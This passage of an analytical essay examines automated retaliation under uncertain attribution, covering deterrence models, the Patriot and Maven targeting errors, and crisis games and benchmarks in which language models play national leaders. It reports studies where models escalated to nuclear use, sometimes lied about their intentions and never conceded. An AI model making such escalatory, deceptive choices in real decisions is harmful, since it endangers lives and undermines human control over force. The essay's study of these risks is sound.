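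In the basic version of the model, the defender decides whether to retaliate only after an attack, when it is too late to deter that attack, so it considers only the benefit of a correct strike and the risk of a mistaken one. In the commitment version, the defender chooses its policy beforehand and has to follow it, so it also considers the attacks that the threat will prevent.

Committing to a retaliation policy in advance helps deter attacks, much as Schelling would have expected. No attacker attacks more often than it would without the commitment. After at least one signal, each attacker also faces at least as much retaliation as it would without the commitment, and normally more. But the best policy may call for less retaliation after weaker signals.

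Baliga and colleagues show this with a single attacker who has an opportunity to attack half the time, and a defender who may receive no warning, a weak signal or a strong one. The weak signal is equally likely whether or not there was an attack, while the strong signal is three times as likely after an attack as without one. If the defender can't commit to a response in advance, the attacker takes every opportunity, so even after a weak signal there is a 50 per cent chance that an attack occurred. The defender retaliates half the time after either signal.

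When the defender can commit in advance, it retaliates 75 per cent of the time after the strong signal and never after the weak one. The attacker then attacks only when it has a lot to gain, and the overall chance of an attack falls from a half to a quarter. Retaliating after the weak signal wouldn't deter attacks, because attacking doesn't make that signal any more likely.

A threat to retaliate changes the behaviour of states close to the threshold for attacking, and works best against those whose attacks are easy to identify. It makes no difference to states that gain so much from an attack that they will attack anyway, or so little that they never would. The best target for a tougher policy may therefore not be the richest or most aggressive enemy. Baliga and colleagues also criticise a 2010 proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack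 from their territory. A server's location is weak evidence of who is responsible, and a larger share of the remaining alerts would be false as the policy deterred more attacks.

That share could be large under the earlier figures. Suppose there is only one possible attacker, 1 event in 1,000 is an attack, and software retaliates after every alert. Attacking raises the attacker's risk of retaliation from 1 to 99 per cent, which would deter almost anyone. But ten out of eleven retaliatory strikes would follow false alarms. If the threat then reduced attacks to 1 event in 10,000, false alarms would trigger about 99 out of 100 strikes.

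### Automation as a way of keeping the promise

Applying the model to automated retaliation is an inference, because the paper does not discuss software that retaliates by itself. The paper does mention pre-delegation and doctrine that punishes disobedient commanders. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, an essay by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, recommends policy declarations, treaties and standing military orders.

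Automatic retaliation would be a strong commitment if the enemy believed it would happen. Software could also follow a policy of striking hard on clear evidence and not at all on weak evidence, without the political pressure to look tough that leaders face. However, automation may commit a state to retaliation much more firmly than to restraint. A government can build a system that it can't stop from firing, but if the system doesn't fire, a president can still order a strike by other means.

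The designers would also have to decide whether the software should consider who has been attacking lately. If it does, it will stop retaliating against B when A's share of attacks rises to 90 per cent, so B can attack without being struck. If it doesn't, it will continue to strike B whenever the evidence points to B. B will then still face an 85 per cent risk of retaliation for a detected attack, so it has less reason to attack, but 61 per cent of the strikes on B will be in response to attacks by A. Better programming can't remove this trade-off, but more accurate identification would make it less severe.

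Deterrence also depends on the choice of weapon. In the model, adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's arsenal never increases attacks, but adding a milder one can, because a defender unsure who attacked may use it where it would otherwise have used the harsher one. An automatic cyber counterattack that does little damage might therefore weaken deterrence if it replaced a slower but harsher response. This result is not a good reason to connect the software to missiles, and Baliga and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out some objections to harsher weapons, such as the danger of making nuclear first use seem normal.

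### Counter-retaliation, haste and secrecy

The game ends when the defender retaliates, so nobody in the model can respond to the retaliation. In the scenario that opens the essay by Baliga and colleagues, a wrongly blamed country does respond. Iranian hackers steal plans for an American fighter jet through a Chinese server, using North Korean techniques. The United States blames China and paralyses its military networks for a week. China thinks the accusation is a pretext and attacks the power grid around Washington. The American president then orders a missile strike that kills two dozen Chinese coders.

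The model can include the risk of such a war only as part of the cost of a mistake. If a mistaken strike might start a war, *y* becomes very small relative to that cost. At *y* = 0.01, the defender should retaliate only if it is more than 99 per cent sure, a level of confidence that few attribution systems could justify.

Baliga and colleagues suggest that uncertainty might also limit escalation, because a state hit by a mistaken strike may not know who carried it out. There would be less uncertainty if one country had declared that its software automatically retaliates within minutes, because that country would be the obvious suspect after a sudden attack.

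Retaliating quickly has no advantage in the model either. The defender receives all its evidence at once and cannot wait for more, but delaying a punishment does not reduce the harm to the attacker. In reality, the threat of a delayed response may be less frightening because an attacker might hope that the victim's anger will fade, but committing in advance is supposed to solve that problem. Speed does matter if retaliation would stop an attack in progress, which is one of the benefits *y* can represent.

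The finding that better attribution can backfire assumes that attackers know roughly what the defender can detect. If they don't know about an improvement, they can't exploit it, and the defender can only gain. But a promise to retaliate can't deter attackers who don't know about it. Making cyber threats public is difficult because, according to War on the Rocks, demonstrating a cyber weapon can prompt an opponent to patch the flaw it uses. A state can display a missile without this risk.

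### When it pays to let an attack pass

Some victims know who attacked them and still do nothing. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) opens with the example of Syria, which did not immediately acknowledge that Israel had destroyed a nuclear facility Syria was building. Accusing Israel without being able to punish it would have made Syria look weak.

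In the model, one state can attack another, and the victim decides whether to blame the attacker. Blame hurts the attacker only if the attacker is vulnerable, for instance to a counterattack or to diplomatic embarrassment. The victim gains *g* by blaming a vulnerable attacker. A victim that can't tell whether the attacker is vulnerable loses *C* if it blames an invulnerable one and *n* if it stays silent. It should assign blame if it puts the chance that the attacker is vulnerable above (*C* − *n*) / (*g* + *C*).

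With *C* at 4, *n* at 1 and *g* at 2, the victim should be more than 50 per cent sure who attacked before it retaliates. If public anger makes silence more damaging and raises *n* to 3, the threshold falls to about 17 per cent. The government can then justify retaliating when it is much less sure who attacked, even though the evidence hasn't changed.

Edwards and colleagues conclude that the victim rarely benefits from improving its attribution. An attacker that can't be hurt will attack anyway, and even a vulnerable one will attack if its gain exceeds the harm from blame. The victim can deter attacks only by reducing the gain or increasing the harm. Baliga and colleagues are more hopeful about attribution, partly because retaliation in their model always harms its target.

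Robert Axelrod, one of the paper's authors, rejected the idea that a victim should always blame and retaliate, because "the attacker may not be vulnerable", according to Research & Development World. Software that always retaliates removes the option of letting an attack pass. To keep that option, the software would have to assess who was responsible, whether retaliation would hurt the attacker, and what the attacker would do next.

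### Boasting about retaliation

A state that cannot show its weapons may still claim to have them. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender with either strong or weak means of retaliation who can claim anything without penalty. The model has only one possible attacker, so the defender can be wrong about whether that attacker struck but can't confuse it with another suspect. An earlier version, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019), gives the numerical results.

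Full honesty is impossible in the model because, if attackers believed every claim, one kind of defender would always gain by pretending to be the other. Partly honest claims can still make an attack less likely. In one example, the chance falls from 77 per cent without informative claims to 72 per cent with them. A strong defender in that example always claims to be strong, and a weak one does so a little less than half the time.

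By the paper's formulas, the attacker attacks 87 per cent of the time after the defender claims strength and 41 per cent of the time after it admits weakness. The modest improvement therefore does not come from claims of strength scaring the attacker off. A defender who has claimed strength retaliates whatever its evidence, so the attacker gets hit even if it does nothing and has little reason to hold back. A defender who has admitted weakness retaliates only on evidence of an attack, and then only some of the time. This fits the rule in the model by Baliga and colleagues that an attacker cares about how much attacking adds to its risk.

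Khrushchev's claims about his rockets were probably a boast of this kind. A state that announces automatic retaliation also has trouble being believed, because outsiders can't easily check that the software exists or that nobody can switch it off. For the threat to deter them, they must also believe that the software won't retaliate against them when they have done nothing.

In another example, the defender's claims raise the chance of an attack from 26 to 73 per cent but still leave the defender slightly better off, with an average loss of 0.249 instead of 0.260. Welburn and colleagues call this "anti-deterrence". With more real attacks, the defender wastes fewer strikes on false alarms, and more of the attacks come when it is strong enough to answer them well. But the example assumes that a strong defender undoes 90 per cent of the harm from an attack by retaliating correctly. That might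 be possible if retaliation stops a theft halfway through, but not if the attack has already destroyed a power station.

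## Human review of machine judgments: Patriot in 2003 and Maven in 2026

A government that does not want software to retaliate on its own can require an officer to approve every strike. The protection this gives depends on what the officer can add after a machine has labelled something as hostile. There is no publicly known case of an officer reviewing software's judgment about which state carried out an attack, but American forces have long reviewed simpler judgments. People had the power to stop three attacks that hit the wrong targets. Two were in 2003, when crews of the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft after its software had reported enemy missiles. The third was in 2026, when American forces used an AI system to prepare strikes on Iran and hit a school that a military database still listed as an enemy base.

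### How Patriot classifies and fires

Patriot's computer classifies each object on radar by flight path and other characteristics. The battery also sends the object a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which friendly aircraft should answer automatically. If no answer comes, the computer is more likely to classify the object as hostile.

Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that Patriot has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it, so the operator is "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is "on the loop". An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

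Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks the mode suited Safeguard, since people will accept a high risk of error in a nuclear war. Patriot covers lower airspace, where ambiguous tracks are much more common. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War, in which ballistic missiles arrived too quickly for manual control. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper. A specialist on the Army's inquiry into the 2003 losses later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

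### The British Tornado

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As the second began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The symbol on the crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. The battery queried the aircraft and got no reply. The crew fired, killing both airmen aboard.

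The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the official British summary, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But a crew that believes a missile is about to hit its radar has a strong reason to fire quickly.

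The wrong label came from criteria that were too broad. Programmers had written them to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have covered only the known threat from Iraq. The IFF reply was missing because the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the airmen had no warning of it in the cockpit.

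The battery could have sent a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, though a power failure might have prevented a reply to that query as well.

The crew also lacked a wider picture of the airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. When they fired the missile, nearly everything they knew about the target came from the Patriot system. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had spent little time on false alarms.

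The Patriot crew followed the rules. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, from the American Forces Press Service (2004), reported that American investigators found no negligence and that nobody faced charges or discipline. Several British recommendations concerned steps to take long before a crew has to decide whether to fire. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry wanted every aircraft to test its IFF with a controller after take-off and to have a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

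### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had Patriot batteries keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley says commanders apparently wanted a second look before each launch.

On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot returning to his aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) described the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook White's F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery also reported a missile, and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the unit that battery was defending. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command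 centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

In Hawley's account, however, the officer directing the batteries meant only to prepare the launchers when he said, "Bring your launchers to ready". The batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer either didn't know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The two accounts are compatible if this order is what Central Command's summary calls a launch order. If Hawley is right, the second look failed because the officer didn't realise he was making the final decision.

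There may have been no missile-like object. Hawley attributes the track to radar interference and thinks that the interceptor, finding no missile, homed in on the nearby jet. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that when neighboring Patriot radars followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile tracks. If this happened, the second battery's report was not independent confirmation.

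Two batteries that each misread one track in 100 would both misread the same track once in 10,000 cases if their errors were independent, but once in 100 if whatever misled one always misled the other. Operators who saw two matching reports had no easy way to tell which figure applied.

An Army board thought the officer had enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers the board's judgment hindsight. Central Command announced no punishment.

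### Rare errors among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably destroyed them all, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. Patriot also wrongly fired on friendly aircraft twice. That is about once for every 20,000 flights, but it is also two of Patriot's eleven engagements, or almost one in five.

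Operators needed to be suspicious of every alarm in these conditions, but their training had taught them to trust the alarms. The Defense Science Board wrote that the largely automatic procedure, and the trust in software that went with it, suited heavy missile attacks but fitted this war poorly. It also found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very badly, as it had in many training exercises. An aircraft's failure to answer an IFF query is good evidence that it is hostile only if friendly aircraft nearly always answer.

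The board recommended repairing IFF, sharing more information between air-defence systems and giving operators more control. The Air Force had already gone further after White's death, barring Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. This meant that someone who was not under attack would review each shot. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a review, and Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that needed intercepting.

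The Army later taught operators to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that it had not lengthened their training much. Similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control.

Having a human approve each shot also does not help when the machine misses an attack. In 1991 a timing error in Patriot's software built up during long continuous operation, and the system failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing* notes that specialists knew about the error and had already written the correction that the system at Dhahran needed.

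### What Maven does

Patriot classifies objects in flight, while the Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, helps staff choose targets on the ground. Maven combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence and presents the result to planners and commanders. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* relays a Washington Post report that the military used Maven to generate and prioritise targets in the 2026 war with Iran. An essay in War on the Rocks says that Maven ran Claude, Anthropic's language model.

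Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI helped staff process vast amounts of information quickly and that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Officially, then, Maven recommends targets and people approve them. No public evidence suggests that Maven judges which state started a conflict. The American government had chosen its enemy before anyone used Maven to list Iranian targets, so the war provides evidence about human review of targets but only indirect evidence about human review of attribution.

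The indirect evidence is still useful. An officer who approves a target from Maven's list depends on stored information about what a building is, just as one who approves retaliation for a cyberattack may depend on stored information about who controls a server. Either record can be years out of date.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Pentagon's internal inquiry put the number of children killed at 123, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which relays a Bloomberg report. A UN-backed fact-finding mission counted more than 150 dead in all.

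The building was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound. By 2017, satellite images showed that walls and separate entrances divided it from the military area, and images from 2018 showed a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noted changes in 2019. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that the analyst entered them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff reviewed the building again in later years but did not correct that database.

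The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what is known about its findings comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg. In their account, some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that look for risks to civilians, and no member of those teams reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

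Palantir's reply may be correct, since there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. But software can work as designed while its users rely on it for a check it does not perform. Palantir later added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to reject it. One person familiar with the tools said they had already found some anomalies. The tools would presumably have caught the error at Minab only if they could read the 2019 note or compare the record with newer images.

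The UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack at Minab and in a second strike. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the mission's report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman responded that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. An independent American investigation began in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence.

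| | Tornado | F/A-18 | Minab school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what detected the target? | Patriot's radar | Patriot radars, probably through a false track | Analysts, years earlier |
| Who labelled it hostile? | Patriot's computer | Patriot's computer, then operators at three posts | A database that staff had not updated |
| Who released the weapon? | The battery's crew | The command centre, perhaps unintentionally | Human commanders, according to Central Command |
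| How much time was there? | About a minute | Not published, but very short | Perhaps minutes for the final check, after years in which the error was visible |
| What could a human still stop? | The launch or the missile in flight | The launch or the missile in flight | The strike, until launch |

### How much time reviewers had

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The essay in War on the Rocks calculates that this left about 86 seconds for each decision, which assumes that one person decided every case. Twenty teams working in parallel would each have had almost half an hour per target. Staff had also prepared many of the targets before the war began.

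But the preparation was also fast. People familiar with the Pentagon's review said that staff had needed hours to draw up proposed target lists in earlier conflicts, and that Maven helped cut much of that work to minutes. The order for an overwhelming first assault shortened the time further.

Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September doubted whether human approval was enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Cooper's assurance that humans had the final say does not answer the witnesses' question, which was whether the person with that authority could tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

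The Patriot crew had to act within a minute to save themselves, but the time limit for the commanders who approved the strike on Minab came from the plan for the assault. The school wasn't moving, and the military could have left doubtful buildings for the second day or the second week.

More time would have helped only if someone had used it to check a source other than the main database, which listed the site as a military base. A few minutes with a recent satellite image might have been enough to raise doubts.

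### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on a wrong verdict, as the Tornado's loss illustrates. It can also lead them to overlook a problem because the machine has not flagged it, as officials say happened at Central Command.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this tendency in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to follow it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

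If soldiers behave the same way, a short course on AI might make them trust it more without teaching them when it fails. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Officers have more training, as well as superiors, deadlines and a fear of missing a real attack. The experiment can't show how these would affect them.

Deferring to a machine is often sensible. Suppose software is right in 95 of 100 cases and an officer working alone is right in 80. An officer who always accepts the software's answer makes five mistakes, while one who always ignores it makes 20. To make fewer than five, he must correct more of the software's mistakes than he adds by rejecting its correct answers. If he catches three of the five but also rejects four correct answers, he ends up with six mistakes. He needs to know in which situations the software fails, or to have evidence that it did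 not use, because general confidence or suspicion doesn't help him identify which answers are wrong.

Too little trust in automation can also be dangerous. Hawley supports a high degree of automation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because operators who insist on checking each missile may be overwhelmed. An essay on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief makes a similar case for the Octopus, an interceptor drone that destroys incoming Russian drones without human approval for each one. Requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents. These arguments support automatic interception but not automatic retaliation.

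### When people make the mistake

People also misidentify targets when the machine is right. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, like an attacking warplane. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

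The crew misread correct information, but the system's design probably contributed. *Machine Failing* describes how Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam, argued unsuccessfully for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, the crew had to compare altitude readings taken at different times. Aegis may also have automatically changed the airliner's track number, so that sailors who asked about the old number got data on an American plane that was landing.

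A pilot made the opposite mistake in the 2003 war. An American Patriot battery's radar mistakenly locked on to his American F-16, so he took the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile. Nobody died.

These accidents have continued despite more experience with such systems. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American Super Hornet fighter. Someone on the radio had called, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy's investigation, released a year later (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025), found that the officer on watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement (Marine Corps Times, *Five minutes of chaos*, 2025). An officer supervising an automatic retaliation system could also interrupt it, but might be just as slow to do so.

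People can also blame the wrong state without software. The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iranian forces for the Minab strike, although some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. An official's approval would not have made the first statements more accurate, whether they were a mistake or an excuse.

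All this weakens the case for trusting human judgment under pressure, but it doesn't justify letting software decide alone. A confused officer's mistake usually affects one ship, while an overly broad classification rule applies to every battery running the same software, and the coalition had about 60 Patriot units in 2003. Human errors also tend to be worst when time is short, so a government can reduce them by giving people longer to decide when the threat allows.

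### What a reviewer needs

A review can change the outcome only if the reviewer has enough time for new information to arrive. A slightly longer wait would probably have saved the Tornado, because its path was changing. Retaliation against a state can usually wait much longer.

Reviewers also need evidence that does not come from the machine. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov's crew could compare the software's alarm with the satellite's picture. The Patriot crew had no comparable check, and those who approved the Minab strike apparently did not use one. Independent evidence for an attribution might be an intercepted conversation, the victim's logs or a call to the accused government.

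The essay in War on the Rocks proposes using AI as a permanent critic that looks for reasons to reject each recommendation. This could help, particularly if the critic has access to records that the first system lacks. The essay also warns that software can determine which options a commander sees. A reviewer who receives only a list of likely culprits can reject a name on it, but may not think of one that is missing.

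Reviewers must be able to refuse in practice as well as on paper. A Patriot operator could decline to fire, but he was trained to trust the system and might have died if he wrongly held fire. The Air Force solved part of this problem by moving the decision to someone outside the battery. Someone reviewing retaliation against a state should likewise be able to say "not yet" without having to prove that the suspect is innocent. In British targeting practice, a legal adviser also judges whether a strike would be lawful, while a policy adviser separately judges whether it would be wise, since a strike may be unwise even if the attribution is correct.

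Finally, there must be few enough cases for people to examine. Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 Russian targets a week, according to The Cipher Brief's essay. The essay warns that exhausted staff could approve whatever the software recommends. One reviewer working around the clock would have about 50 seconds for each target. Ten reviewers at a time would have about eight minutes, which may be enough to recognise a tank but not to investigate who ordered an attack.

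Decisions to strike another state are rare, so a government can assign a team to each one and give it weeks. Automated cyber counterattacks could be far more frequent, and their reviewers might have only minutes for each, like the two directors of the American hacking programme. The government would then have to hire many more reviewers, limit what the software may propose, or admit that nobody is really reviewing its judgments.

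## Crisis games in which machines choose the response

A government whose officers cannot review every case may let software choose the response as well. No government has published a record of software choosing how to retaliate against a state, so the evidence comes from crisis games, in which people or language models play the leaders of countries. In most of these games, the players know who attacked them. A few games and surveys with human participants have left the attacker's identity uncertain, but no published game appears to have tested how a language model's response changes with its confidence about who attacked.

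### RAND's 2020 wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research institute RAND, examines what happens to deterrence when machines make some of the decisions. Its wargame set China against the United States, Japan and South Korea in a future where all of them had AI and autonomous weapons. According to a turn-by-turn account from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, China left many battlefield decisions to AI but still had crews on its ships and submarines. The Americans and Japanese had people make the decisions and used machines for much of the fighting.

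China first declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the AI system that advised Chinese commanders, but the carrier was not modern enough for this to matter much. The Americans and Japanese then held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous. Players used such settings to signal resolve, but China watched the exercises without responding.

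China's AI next sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could see no point in this, and the blockade failed. China moved on to unrestricted submarine warfare, sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, and shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. The Americans and Japanese then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths in the game. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on both fleets. The fleets withdrew, China declared victory, and the game ended, though the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

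Yuna Wong, who led the study, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines had escalated in ways that humans "didn't expect and couldn't manage". RAND's summary attributes this to the speed of the autonomous systems. The turn-by-turn account suggests that it had more to do with the Americans' failure to understand the blockade and how easily China attacked uncrewed vehicles. People, rather than the machines, apparently decided to sink the submarine.

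The players in this game did not have to identify the attacker. The Americans knew that the destroyer was Chinese, but not whether its actions were a threat, a test or a software error. This was only one game. Neither side had such forces in 2020, so the machines' behaviour presumably reflected what the players and designers imagined AI would do.

Other games suggest why leaders might hand over decisions. In the wargames described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), fear of cyberattacks on a player's own nuclear forces encouraged pre-delegation and automation, much as fear of decapitation had led to Perimeter. It created no immediate incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons.

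### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have since put real software in the leaders' place. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run imaginary countries, with options ranging from sending a message to launching a full nuclear attack. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in no predictable pattern, and in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use. The explanation generated for one full nuclear attack was "I just want to have peace in the world." It came from GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that a government would be unlikely to buy because it lacks the extra training that makes a model a usable assistant.

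In one example, Green was accused of a cyberattack, but it was uncertain whether the accusation was true. The model playing Purple tried to calm things down, called for "transparent dialogue" and thanked Blue for coordinating an investigation. A careful government would do the same, but one example can't establish how often models respond this way.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the scenario.

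Payne (2026) ran much longer games in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention, which could be a lie, and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats or displayed its nuclear forces. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position.

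Deadlines seemed to make a large difference to GPT-5.2. It reached the tactical nuclear level in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. The result is still relevant to automated retaliation, because a system built to retaliate within minutes always has a deadline.

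Each player in Payne's games could identify its opponent but could not always tell whether the opponent's actions were deliberate. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model about the change, while its opponent saw only the resulting action. GPT-5.2 twice ended up in all-out nuclear war this way after choosing something less extreme. A state that traced the July 2026 attack to OpenAI's servers would have faced the same uncertainty about intent.

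### Different answers to the same question

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with single questions instead of a whole game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers inserted real countries. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a nuclear-armed state whether to choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The study varied the countries and wording, ran each question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers across all 151 scenarios.

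These models look more restrained than Payne's. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8 per cent (ERNIE) and 23 per cent (GLM) of their answers. Both are Chinese models, and nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9 per cent of its answers, and was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

Part of the difference comes from counting nuclear use per turn rather than per game. Payne's games lasted 16 turns on average, and a model with a 1.9 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so at least once in about 26 per cent of games of that length. That is still far below the 64 to 86 per cent Payne found. The rest of the difference may arise because the models in Payne's games faced an opponent that also escalated, in a contest that one side had to win. The two studies also used mostly different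 models.

Jensen and colleagues found that the models often answered inconsistently. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. The researchers had shuffled the options each time and used a temperature setting that let the models vary their answers. A defence ministry could lower the temperature to make the answers more consistent, but this might only hide the problem. If a model chooses force in three runs out of five and a threat in the other two, an official who gets "force" every time at the lower temperature cannot tell how close the choice was.

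The answers also depended on details of the prompt. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. Three of the models chose nuclear options more often when the prompt added that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, had already found that rewording a prompt, or just rerunning it, could change a model's decision.

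Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. Touchent investigates whether a language's cultural associations can make models more restrained. If they can, a ministry could make a model more cautious by changing the language it reasons in, but the next change to the prompt might undo the effect.

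Running the same model more often does not show whether its advice is good. War on the Rocks compares this to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher has his thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise but wrong weight. The magazine also points out that wargames played by language models provide evidence about the models, not about how people would behave in a real crisis.

### From a game to a weapon

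The models in these studies weren't connected to weapons, and the designers of a real system could give it far fewer actions to choose from. Software that can only block traffic or call an officer cannot launch a missile, however aggressive the same model was in Payne's games. Limiting the available actions is therefore a more dependable safeguard than relying on the model to be cautious. But it doesn't prevent misidentification. If the only forceful action allowed is sinking one of the culprit's patrol ships, the software can still sink the wrong country's ship.

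The list of five escalation options in the study by Jensen and colleagues was too short because it did not include finding out more about what had happened. A model would have had to answer "no escalation" whether its choice was to investigate first or to treat the matter as closed. The imaginary Purple could ask for an investigation because its game let countries send messages.

### When people do not know who attacked

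Human players have faced this uncertainty in several games. Harding (2025), in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, describes three games run by CSIS in which senior experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks played the American cabinet after a deadly cyberattack. They could propose any response, and the certainty of the attribution differed between the games:

| | Russia game | China game | Iran game |
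|---|---|---|---|
| Target of the cyberattack | Power grid, in winter | Water plant in Chicago | Hoover Dam |
| Harm | A few indirect deaths | Thousands poisoned, some dead | Thousands dead |
| Confidence in the attribution | Very low | Low | High |
| Times players said "kinetic" | 2 | 6 | 20 |

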